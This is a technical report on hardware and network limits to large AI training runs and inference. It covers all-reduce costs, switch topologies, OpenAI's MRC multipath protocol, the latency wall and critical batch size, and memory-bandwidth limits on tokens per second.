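Nvidia's current domain joins 72 chips in one rack. The previous generation, Blackwell, also joined 72, using only copper cables and giving each chip 1.8 TB per second, according to a presentation by Nvidia (2025). The links have since become faster. Domains can also be smaller. *HCCL* (2026) describes racks that hold 16 of Meta's own MTIA 300 chips.

Nvidia planned to double the domain to 144 chips with a new rack called Kyber, according to *Nvidia пришлось отложить проект самой мощной стойки ускорителей Rubin Ultra* (MPAK, 2026). Problems with a large circuit board in the rack have reportedly delayed it to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Both articles rely on the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. If the reports are right, 72 chips will remain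 the practical size of an Nvidia domain for some time, and larger jobs will have to send more of their data over the slower network.

### What an all-reduce costs

In the simplest all-reduce, each chip sends its whole set of numbers to every other chip. With p chips and M bytes per set, each chip sends (p − 1) × M bytes, or 63 full copies in a group of 64.

A ring all-reduce needs much less traffic. The software arranges the chips in a circle, and each chip divides its data into p equal chunks. With four chips, the exchange works like this:

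1. Each chip sends one chunk to its right-hand neighbour and receives a different chunk from its left-hand neighbour. It adds the numbers it received to its own copy of that chunk.
2. For two more rounds, each chip passes on the chunk it has just updated. Every chip now holds the final total for one of the four chunks.
3. The chips pass these finished chunks around the circle for another three rounds, until every chip has all four.

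In general there are 2(p − 1) rounds, and each chip sends M/p bytes per round. Suppose that a message takes a latency L plus its size divided by the bandwidth B. The total time is then

T = 2(p − 1) × L + 2 × (p − 1)/p × M/B

The first term is the latency, which grows with the number of chips. The second is the time spent moving the data, which hardly changes as a large group grows, because (p − 1)/p approaches 1 and each chip sends almost twice its own data.

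Falcon-180B, the earlier example, has 64 replicas, and each chip holds 2.8 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 5.6 GB at two bytes each. With 100 GB per second and a latency of 6.5 microseconds, the two terms are

latency: 126 × 6.5 microseconds = 0.8 milliseconds

data: 2 × 63/64 × 5.6/100 seconds = 110 milliseconds

Latency hardly matters here, since the latency and bandwidth terms would be equal only at about 8,600 replicas. Even at 36% of the bandwidth, as on Meta's busiest shared links, sending the data would take about 310 milliseconds, or 1.5% of a 20-second step. Chips can also hide part of this time by sending gradients while the backward pass is still running. Replicas can be in different buildings because the transfer adds so little to each step.

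For small messages, the latency term dominates, and a tree is usually faster than a ring. Chips add their numbers in pairs on the way up the tree, then send the total back down. Avesani and colleagues give the number of rounds as about 2 × log₂ p, which is 12 for 64 chips, compared with 126 for a ring. The total traffic is the same, but links near the top can become bottlenecks when messages are large.

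### Dividing the same work among more chips

Adding chips to a fixed amount of work reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its communication. In tensor parallelism, t chips share every layer, so each does 1/t of the arithmetic but still sends 2 × (t − 1)/t × M bytes in every all-reduce of M bytes. Going from 8 chips to 16 halves the arithmetic per chip and increases the data it sends by 7%. The ratio of communication to arithmetic is proportional to t − 1, so it more than doubles.

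Data parallelism has the same problem if the batch size is fixed. With twice as many replicas, each processes half as many tokens but exchanges as many gradients as before. Larger batches avoid this up to the critical batch size, beyond which more data per step helps much less.

The small model of Avesani and colleagues shows how much the links matter. The eight chips running it calculate for 1.5 milliseconds between all-reduces of 50 MB each. The table applies the ring formula to larger groups, assuming that the arithmetic divides perfectly among the chips. The fast links carry 900 GB per second in each direction with a latency of 0.5 microseconds, and the network carries 100 GB per second with a latency of 6.5 microseconds.

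| Chips sharing a layer | Arithmetic (ms) | Exchange on fast links (ms) | Exchange over the network (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.80 |

On the fast links, 64 chips finish a round of arithmetic and data exchange in 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 1.60 for eight chips, so eight times the hardware is 4.5 times as fast. Over the network, 16 chips take 1.88 milliseconds and 64 take 1.99, so adding 48 chips makes the job slower.

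Real exchanges can be even slower, because small messages do not reach a link's full bandwidth. Li and colleagues found that the fastest of three connections inside a server needed 128 MB messages to reach full bandwidth, while the slowest needed only 2 MB. A better algorithm than the ring could reduce latency, but it would not remove the ninefold difference in bandwidth.

In training runs of models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that communication for tensor parallelism took 10% to 45% of each step, while pipeline and data parallelism took only about 1%. The data parallelism figure comes mostly from runs with just two replicas. In a ring, each chip sends nearly twice as much data with many replicas as with two, and data parallelism's share of the step grows further if each replica also gets less work.

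Expert parallelism needs fast links for a different reason. Each chip may have to send tokens to any other chip in the group, in an exchange called an all-to-all. If tokens spread evenly over N chips in domains of s chips each, a fraction 1 − s/N of the data must leave its domain. *HCCL* gives the example of 32 chips in racks of 16, where half the data leaves the rack. With 288 chips in domains of 72, three quarters would leave. As this fraction grows, the speed of the exchange falls toward that of the outer network. Traffic is also uneven, since a router may send many tokens to the same expert, though Li and colleagues found that it became more even as training progressed.

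### Switch layers

Beyond the scale-up domain, data passes through switches, and the number of ports on a switch determines how many layers a network needs. Araujo and colleagues use the example of a switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. To avoid oversubscription, a switch in the bottom layer connects 32 ports to chips and 32 to the layer above. With k ports per switch, this design can connect up to

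two layers: k²/2 chips

three layers: k³/4 chips

For k = 64, that gives 2,048 chips with two layers and 65,536 with three. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a fourth layer, some oversubscription or several separate networks. With four layers, a message may pass through seven switches, and each layer adds equipment that costs money and can fail.

The same switch can have its ports split into 512 ports of 100 Gb/s, which is enough to connect 131,072 chips in two layers. Each chip then connects to eight separate networks, called planes, and gets an eighth of its bandwidth from each. A message passes through at most three switches. The two-layer network needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-layer network at full bandwidth.

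By the same formula, three layers of 512-port switches could connect 33.5 million chips, so the number of ports does not strictly limit cluster size at any scale under discussion. It mainly affects cost and latency.

### Congestion and slow links

A network with enough total capacity can still be slow if too much traffic uses the same links. Many AI clusters use RoCE, a standard that lets network cards write directly into the memory of other machines over Ethernet. RoCE normally sends each transfer along a single path so that its packets (the small units in which networks carry data) arrive in order. Two large transfers can therefore end up on the same link while other links are idle. Araujo and colleagues ran a ring all-reduce on 64 chips and found that RoCE generally reached only half the possible speed with one connection per pair of chips, but was faster with 16.

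Congestion also occurs when several chips send to the same destination. In another test, seven senders did this while an unrelated transfer was going to an idle machine in the same rack. RoCE slows senders down when queues build up, and this also cut the unrelated transfer's speed by about 25%. With eight connections the average loss was smaller, but at times the transfer lost 75% of its speed for at least a full second.

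Bonato and colleagues compile measurements of how much networks vary in practice. Latency ranged from 3.6 to 6.5 microseconds on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, and from 1.9 to 132 microseconds on Leonardo, an Italian one.

In synchronous training, every chip has to wait for the slowest transfer. A ring all-reduce cannot start a round until the previous chunk has arrived, so one link at half speed doubles the time the whole ring spends sending data. Delays that are rare for any one chip become common in a large system. If each of 100,000 chips independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a late transfer in any step, about 63% of steps will run late.

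A production job at OpenAI was running on 50,000 chips when an optical transceiver, the part that converts between electrical and light signals, malfunctioned on one switch. Its links to three servers in the job repeatedly went down and came back for about a minute, during which the whole job ran about 25% slower.

### OpenAI's multipath protocol

Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) kept that job from crashing. OpenAI developed MRC with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia and published it in May 2026. Previously, a failed link between a chip's network card and its first switch would have ended the job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). MRC extends RoCE and runs on networks with several planes.

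MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over all planes and typically 128 to 256 paths. The packets can arrive in any order, because each one carries the memory address where its data belongs. When a switch marks packets to signal congestion, the sender temporarily avoids the path they took. If a packet is lost, the sender stops using its path at once and resends the data on another. It then tests the old path in the background until it works again.

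Congestion at the destination can also cause packet loss, so MRC needs to distinguish congestion from a broken path. An overloaded switch removes the packet's contents and forwards only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the data again.

OpenAI also turned off the software that switches normally use to work out routes. The sender writes the full route into each packet, and the switches follow fixed tables. MRC can avoid a failed path within tens of microseconds, while a conventional network may need seconds or tens of seconds to settle on new routes. During one training run on 75,000 chips, engineers had to restart four upper-layer switches. In the case they describe in detail, the job slowed briefly when the switch stopped forwarding data, and the restart itself did not affect it.

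OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest GB200 systems, including the one in Abilene, and Microsoft uses it in its Fairwater data centers. In a test with 42,000 chips exchanging data with their neighbours, each network card reached up to 92 GB per second out of a nominal 100.

There is good evidence that MRC works at scale, but more limited evidence that it outperforms RoCE. Its developers compared the two only on small test systems, the largest with 64 chips. In those tests, MRC was faster in both all-reduce and all-to-all exchanges, and it did not affect the unrelated transfer in the seven-sender test. When 0.1% of packets were lost, MRC's large all-reduces hardly slowed, while RoCE performed poorly. When 1% were lost, MRC reached only about a third of the intended speed.

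The chip's own network card remains a weak point. If all the card's ports share one transceiver and the transceiver fails, the connection breaks and the job cannot continue normally. Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

MRC makes large networks cheaper and more stable, but hardware failures still limit the size of a system. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, network hardware and communication timeouts caused only about 14% of interruptions. Preventing all of these would have increased the average time between interruptions by only about a sixth.

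### Which workloads need a faster network

In October 2026, Bonato and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Microsoft and Sapienza University published the most detailed public study of this question. They recorded real training and inference jobs on up to 4,096 chips and reconstructed each message and calculation, noting which had to finish before others could start. They then varied latency and bandwidth in a model and calculated the shortest possible running time for each setting.

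The largest recording had more than 16 billion operations, too many to analyse at once. But the same exchanges recur throughout a training step, so the researchers could solve each kind once and combine the results. In one small job, 202 exchanges were of only 15 kinds. For the Grok model described below, the researchers checked their predictions against hardware with 16 to 4,096 chips and found errors of around 10%.

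| Workload | Chips | Less bandwidth | More latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 70B | 128 | Much slower below 200 Gb/s | Little effect up to about 100 microseconds |
| Training Grok-1 | 4,096 | Almost no effect | Steadily slower above about 50 microseconds |
| Inference with Llama 8B | 8 | Almost no effect | Small effect |

For Llama 70B, doubling the bandwidth from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halves the time per step, but going beyond 800 Gb/s reduces it little further. The study reports that Llama 70B is nearly 30 times slower at 20 Gb/s than at its baseline. The baseline cannot be the 200 Gb/s given elsewhere in the paper, because in this kind of model a tenfold cut in bandwidth can slow a job at most tenfold, but 800 Gb/s would fit.

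Latency slows Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, much more when the job uses more chips. When latency rises from 4 microseconds to one millisecond, a step takes less than 0.3% longer on 16 chips, but almost three times as long on 4,096 chips, rising from about 11 to 31 seconds. When latency is above 50 microseconds, the longest chain of dependent operations contains about 22,500 messages between servers, so each extra microsecond adds 22.5 milliseconds to the step.

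Neither training job slows noticeably at the latencies of current data center networks, which range from 1 to 50 microseconds. Bandwidth is therefore more likely than latency to be the problem for a cluster in one place, at least for models like Llama 70B. Latency matters more on links between distant buildings. It also adds to the minimum time per training step, and so contributes to the latency wall.

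These results are hard to extend to clusters of 100,000 chips. If the chain of messages grew in proportion to the number of chips, it would contain about 550,000 messages at that size, and an extra 10 microseconds per message would add more than five seconds to each step. Engineers would avoid such long rings, for example by using trees or by combining data within each rack first. The study keeps each job's recorded communication methods fixed, so its results don't show how much these changes would help.

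The Llama and Grok jobs also differ in model type, number of chips and hardware, so comparing them does not establish that mixture-of-experts models in general need little bandwidth. Faster chips would spend less time on arithmetic, which could make either job more dependent on the network.

The model also leaves out congestion and lost packets, so real jobs may slow down sooner than it predicts. The researchers did test random delays, by assuming that some messages take 250 microseconds instead of 5. Grok-1 slows by at most 1% if 1% of messages are late, and by 5% if 10% are late. But they calculated these figures as weighted averages of a run with no late messages and a run in which all are late. In a synchronous job, a few late messages can hold up every chip, so the true loss could be considerably larger.

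### Cost and power

The network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models, according to earlier research that Bonato and colleagues cite. Using list prices, they estimate that going from 800 to 1,600 Gb/s would nearly double the cost of the network for 4,096 chips, with only a small gain in speed for Llama 70B. If the network is a fifth of total cost, doubling its price raises the total by a fifth, so the upgrade would pay for itself only if it cut training time by more than a sixth.

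A network with more switches and optical parts also uses more power. OpenAI reports that its two-layer design uses less power than a conventional network with three or four layers, but does not say how much less or what share of a site's power the network uses.

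## The minimum time per training step

Latency hardly slows today's training jobs, but it sets a limit that adding chips cannot raise. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) makes this argument using a simulator, because a direct test would need millions of chips. For a run of a given size, the simulator derives the model's shape and batch size from published trends, tries every way of dividing the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulation is optimistic because it assumes that chips never fail and that every expert receives the same number of tokens.

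They arrive at two thresholds for the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications done in training). Chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and no number of chips can finish a run in three months if it exceeds about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### The latency wall

Epoch AI derives the second threshold, the latency wall. Let N be the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in a batch, n the number of layers, L the latency of one operation and t the time available.

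1. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule, a training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. The model therefore needs 20N tokens.
2. Each step processes B tokens, so training takes 20N/B steps.
3. In each step, the data passes through n layers forwards and then backwards. Each layer has two matrix multiplications in each direction, and each must wait for the one before. If the chips share the layers, they also have to combine their results every time. A step thus contains 4n operations in sequence and takes at least 4nL.
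4. The steps also run one after another, and all of them have to fit into the time available:

(20N/B) × 4nL ≤ t, so N ≤ tB/(80nL)

Epoch AI's example has 120 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training. The shortest possible step is then 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. A normal step in Meta's job on about 100,000 chips takes more than 4,000 times as long. About 1.8 billion of the shortest steps fit into three months, enough for 7.2 quadrillion tokens and a model with 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. At six operations per parameter and token, the compute is

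6 × N × 20N = 120N² ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Inserting the limit for N gives the ceiling in terms of the original quantities:

compute ≤ (3/160) × (tB/(nL))²

The compute ceiling rises with the square of the batch size. A batch ten times as large allows a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, which takes a hundred times as much compute. The square also makes the estimate imprecise, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the ceiling uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

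### The earlier fall in utilisation

The threshold at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP arises for a different reason. Each chip has too little work to do in a step. A run with 100 times the compute of another needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. By the 20-token rule, its model has 10 times as many parameters, but in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario, its batch is only about twice as large. The arithmetic in one step therefore grows about 20-fold, and each chip does about a fifth as much of it.

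As the pieces get smaller, arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations, while the chip moves about 3d² numbers to and from its memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data only by a factor of four. On an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck once the matrices are smaller than about 900 × 900. The links between chips become a bottleneck for the same reason.

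Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the threshold at the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, this happens at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on A100 chips and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100, the newer chip, reaches the threshold at a lower FLOP count because its arithmetic has sped up more than its memory and links.

Beyond this threshold, while bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the number of chips still makes the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

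The simulator also shows how far better hardware would move the threshold for dense models:

| Hardware | Utilisation falls at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight on fast links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Same, with all latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips on fast links | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips on fast links, latencies cut to a tenth | 5 × 10³¹ |

Neither improvement has much effect alone. Nvidia's current racks, with 72 chips on fast links, fall between the first and third rows. The threshold has therefore probably risen since 2024, though the racks' faster chips also need more data to stay fully used.

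### Testing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption of the latency wall at a time, starting from 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

| Change | Largest model | Compute ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 40 million tokens instead of 4 million | 10 times as large | 2 × 10³³ |
| 60 layers instead of 120 | Twice as large | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 10 times as large | 2 × 10³³ |
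| Latency of 90 microseconds | A tenth as large | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Six months instead of three | Twice as large | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | A fifth as large | 4 × 10³⁰ |

The last row follows because, for a given batch size and depth, the wall limits how many tokens a model of any width can train on. Developers often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because these models are cheaper to run afterwards. Such models reach the token limit with less total compute. Training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would raise the ceiling on compute, but Epoch AI dismisses this option because it turns compute into capability less efficiently.

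The assumption about depth is the least studied. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took their trend from the models behind the Chinchilla law, whose number of layers grew roughly with N^0.27. Nobody had tested whether that growth rate was best. In their main scenario, batch size grows with N^(1/3), so the two trends nearly cancel, and Epoch AI puts the wall at about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP when both apply. If developers could keep models at 100 layers while batches continued to grow, the wall would be at about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, according to the paper's formula. Wider, shallower models might perform worse, but how much worse is unknown.

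The 9 microseconds combine two delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100, and they allow a similar time for the network. They think technology like today's could reduce these delays at most about tenfold. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance.

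In practice, latency could be much higher than 9 microseconds. That figure assumes that adding participants doesn't slow an all-reduce, but it slows both ring and tree all-reduces. Existing jobs also run far more operations in sequence than the derivation counts. The Grok-1 job that Bonato and colleagues analysed had a chain of about 22,500 messages per step at high latency, compared with 480 operations in Epoch AI's example. Part of the difference comes from splitting each batch into many portions that go through the pipeline in turn, which lengthens the step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even an efficient pipeline takes three times as long per step as the fastest possible arrangement. Latency would therefore start to reduce utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the ceiling.

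The limit on training time is a commercial judgement. Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and methods become outdated, and so would the finished model. Lengthening runs has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that this trend could end around 2027, after which developers would need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

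### Critical batch size

Batch size has the most room to change. Each gradient is an estimate, based on a sample of text, of the direction that would improve the model on all text. A larger batch helps because averaging over more tokens makes this estimate less noisy. While noise dominates, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, more tokens add little new information.

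Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with a formula from earlier work at OpenAI. If a model needs at least D₀ tokens to reach a certain quality, then with batches of B tokens it needs

tokens = D₀ × (1 + B/B_crit)

Dividing by B gives the number of steps:

steps = D₀/B + D₀/B_crit

B_crit is the critical batch size. The second term does not depend on B, so increasing the batch size cannot reduce the number of steps below D₀/B_crit.

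| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of critical | 1.2 | 6 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Five times critical | 6 | 1.2 |

A developer can thus use more compute to finish training sooner, but only up to a point. The same limit caps the latency wall at the value its formula gives for B = B_crit, even with unlimited chips and enormous batches.

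To measure how B_crit changes as training runs grow, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at many batch sizes and counted the steps each needed to reach a target quality. When they held the data at about 3 billion tokens, B_crit hardly increased with model size. It grew roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, when they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data.

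Zhang and colleagues also enlarged a model either by making it wider or by adding layers, and batch size had the same effect in both cases. A shallow, wide model should therefore be able to use batches as large as a deep one can, which is encouraging for attempts to push back the latency wall by limiting depth.

Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, using different data and training settings, and found nearly the same exponent, 0.462. When they included their larger runs in the fit, the exponent was closer to 0.5. Their formula also fits an older result. It predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT, a 2018 language model trained on 85 billion tokens. The developers of LAMB, an optimiser (a method for turning gradients into weight updates) designed for large batches, had found no further speedup for BERT when they increased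 the batch size from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens.

The two studies define "critical" differently. Zhang and colleagues allow 20% more data than the minimum, and Bergsma and colleagues allow 100% more. The second definition gives a batch five times as large, by the formula above. When both results use the same definition, they differ by only about 20%, apart from the small difference in exponents.

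Extended to larger runs at 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted formulas give the following batch sizes:

| Training tokens | Zhang and colleagues (20% more data) | Bergsma and colleagues (100% more data) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 1.8 million | 6 million |
| 10 trillion | 30 million | 98 million |
| 260 trillion (a dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) | 140 million | 440 million |
| 7.2 quadrillion (Epoch AI's latency wall) | 650 million | 2 billion |

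Only the first row lies within the range that both studies tested. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues went up to 549 billion, but they compared two or more batch sizes only up to 194 billion. The third row therefore extrapolates by a factor of more than 1,000 from Bergsma's study and 10,000 from Zhang's, and the last row goes nearly 30 times further.

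If the trend does hold, both thresholds are much higher. Epoch AI estimates that with the formula of Zhang and colleagues, utilisation would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Using the same formula to derive the latency wall, with depth growing as N^0.27, raises the ceiling to roughly 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. There would still be a wall because the batch size would grow more slowly than the data, so the number of steps would keep increasing.

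Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also consider an even more favourable trend, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. It would move the fall in utilisation to 3 × 10³³ FLOP and the latency wall to as much as 3 × 10³⁶, where a single run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. This trend is weak evidence about the ceiling, because DeepSeek's formula describes the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also treats this as separate from the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues find that DeepSeek's recommendations generally lie between the two for models of modern size, and that the optimal batch size also depends on the amount of data.

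Two 2026 papers support the general picture but don't extend it to frontier scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* fits a new formula for model quality and again finds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps depends on the data and hardly on model size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs on 10.4 billion tokens. Quality barely changed, so all of these batches were below the critical size. This agrees with the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, which gives a critical size of about 4 million tokens for that amount of data, but the batches weren't large enough to locate the critical size itself.

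### Sparse models, optimisers and reinforcement learning

Most of these calculations are for dense models. For a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, let E be the ratio of total to active parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model still needs 20 tokens per total parameter. It then takes as many steps as a dense model of the same total size but does only 1/E of the arithmetic, which lowers the compute ceiling by a factor of E. Reflection's Beam uses about one parameter in 21, so the ceiling for a model with that ratio would be about 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10³¹.

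Larger batches could cancel this effect. Each expert processes only a fraction of the batch, so a sparse model may be able to use more tokens per step. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of E, the ceiling returns to its value for dense models. If the batch size grows faster than that, sparse models can exceed the dense ceiling. The ceiling would also return to the dense value if the right amount of data depended only on the active parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list both questions as open. In their main scenario, they assume square-root growth, and utilisation on H100s then falls at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, somewhat higher than for dense models.

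A better optimiser could raise the critical batch size. Second-order methods estimate how the gradient changes as the weights move, so they can take longer steps when the gradient is accurate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think such methods might greatly increase the critical batch size but doubt that they will ever be practical for the largest runs, because the estimates take a lot of computation and are often unreliable. The measurements above used Adam, the standard optimiser, and its variant AdamW. Bergsma and colleagues caution that their results on training settings may not carry over to approximate second-order methods such as Shampoo.

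Reinforcement learning can make the minimum time per training step much longer. In this later stage of training, the model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns from the scores. It writes each answer one token at a time, and each token needs a forward pass through all the layers. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per operation, a forward pass takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 22 seconds. If every update has to wait for new answers of that length, only about 360,000 updates fit into three months, compared with 1.8 billion in the original example.

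More chips can write more answers at once, but they cannot finish a single answer sooner than this. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model while the current one writes the next set. How much compute such a run can use then depends on how many answers per update are still useful. The studies by Zhang and Bergsma and their colleagues measured only pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, so they do not settle how many that is.

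### The largest known training run

The largest known run is well below both thresholds. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to New York Times figures summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is about twice the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run in an undated summary by Epoch AI. Astra's total is about a twentieth of the compute at which utilisation would begin to fall and a twenty-thousandth of the original latency wall. If part of that total went into reinforcement learning, the pretraining run was smaller.

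Even larger runs may be under way. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Elon Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceX's Colossus 2 site was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. SpaceX had not released Grok 5 by early December. A dense 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than half of the first threshold.

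SpaceX's 10-trillion-parameter model is almost certainly sparse. In December 2025, Lee expected Colossus 2 to have capacity for more than 40 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2026 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a dense version of the model would occupy the whole site for about 15 months. If the model used one parameter in 21, like Beam, it would need only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

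Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training runs growing at that rate from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about six. In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but its estimate of growth at the time, four to five times a year, implied closer to four years.

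The planned sites are consistent with the later date. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. If Microsoft devoted the whole site to one training run for three months, the run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The latency wall is much further away when measured by cost than by extrapolating past growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A run at the original latency wall would cost 20 times as much, so chips would have to become far cheaper before latency, rather than cost, limited training runs.

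## Limits on a system that runs a trained model

Running a trained model does not update its weights, so there are no gradients to exchange. An AI service normally runs many copies of the same model, each on its own group of chips. Memory and latency limit how large each copy can be and how fast it can generate text, but they put almost no limit on the number of copies.

### How a model answers

*SiFAR* (2026), a proposal for faster exchanges between chips, divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. All the prompt's tokens are already known, so the chips can process them in parallel, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each.

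The chips store some intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new one. This KV cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, and the chips have to hold both it and the weights in memory. Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and the prefill chips then send the finished cache to the decode chips.

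### Memory and the size of one copy

Memory capacity determines the smallest number of chips that can run a copy of a model. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates the requirements for Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, at one byte per number. A user with a context of 64,000 tokens needs about 16 GB of cache. For 32 such users, the cache is 504 GB, more than the weights, and the copy needs 881 GB in total. Four of Nvidia's GB300 chips can hold that. A full rack of 72 has about 20 TB, enough for the weights of a 40-trillion-parameter model at four bits each, but with no room left for the cache.

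Memory bandwidth limits speed, because the chips must read the weights again for every forward pass. For a dense model with a single user, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit as

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

An H100 chip reads 3.3 TB per second. It needs 42 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, so it cannot generate more than 24 tokens per second. By the same calculation, a phone that reads 77 GB per second can run an 8-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights at about 19 tokens per second.

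More chips can read the weights faster, since each reads only its own share, but they have to combine their results in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts both effects into one formula. For N chips and one microsecond per hop between neighbours,

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2(√N − 1) microseconds + size of the weights / (N × memory bandwidth)

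The square root appears because large groups cut each matrix in both directions, so only about √N chips take part in any one exchange. With 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, the formula gives these results for Llama 3 70B on H100s:

| Chips | Exchanges (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |
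| 400 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 82 |

The copy is fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down. The formula exaggerates the slowdown in the last rows, because engineers would switch to tree-shaped exchanges in large groups. Using a more detailed model with realistic delays, Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B runs fastest on 48 chips and GPT-4, based on reports of its design, on 460. Training clusters use far more chips than either.

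Faster memory also helps less than would be expected from the simple bandwidth limit. At the best system size, time per token is roughly proportional to the cube root of the time one chip needs to read all the weights, so doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%.

### The latency floor

Even with infinitely fast memory, the exchanges would take time. The minimum of 2.16 milliseconds per forward pass from the reinforcement learning example, with 120 layers, two exchanges per layer and 9 microseconds for each, allows about 460 tokens per second for one sequence. Adding chips cannot raise this rate, but the other assumptions matter a great deal:

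| Exchanges per layer | Delay per exchange (microseconds) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2.16 | 463 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.32 | 231 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 1,852 |

Two exchanges are enough when few chips share a layer. For larger groups, Erdil counts four, one for each matrix multiplication that must wait for the previous one. Some models, such as Google's PaLM, run the two halves of each layer in parallel, which can reduce the four exchanges to two.

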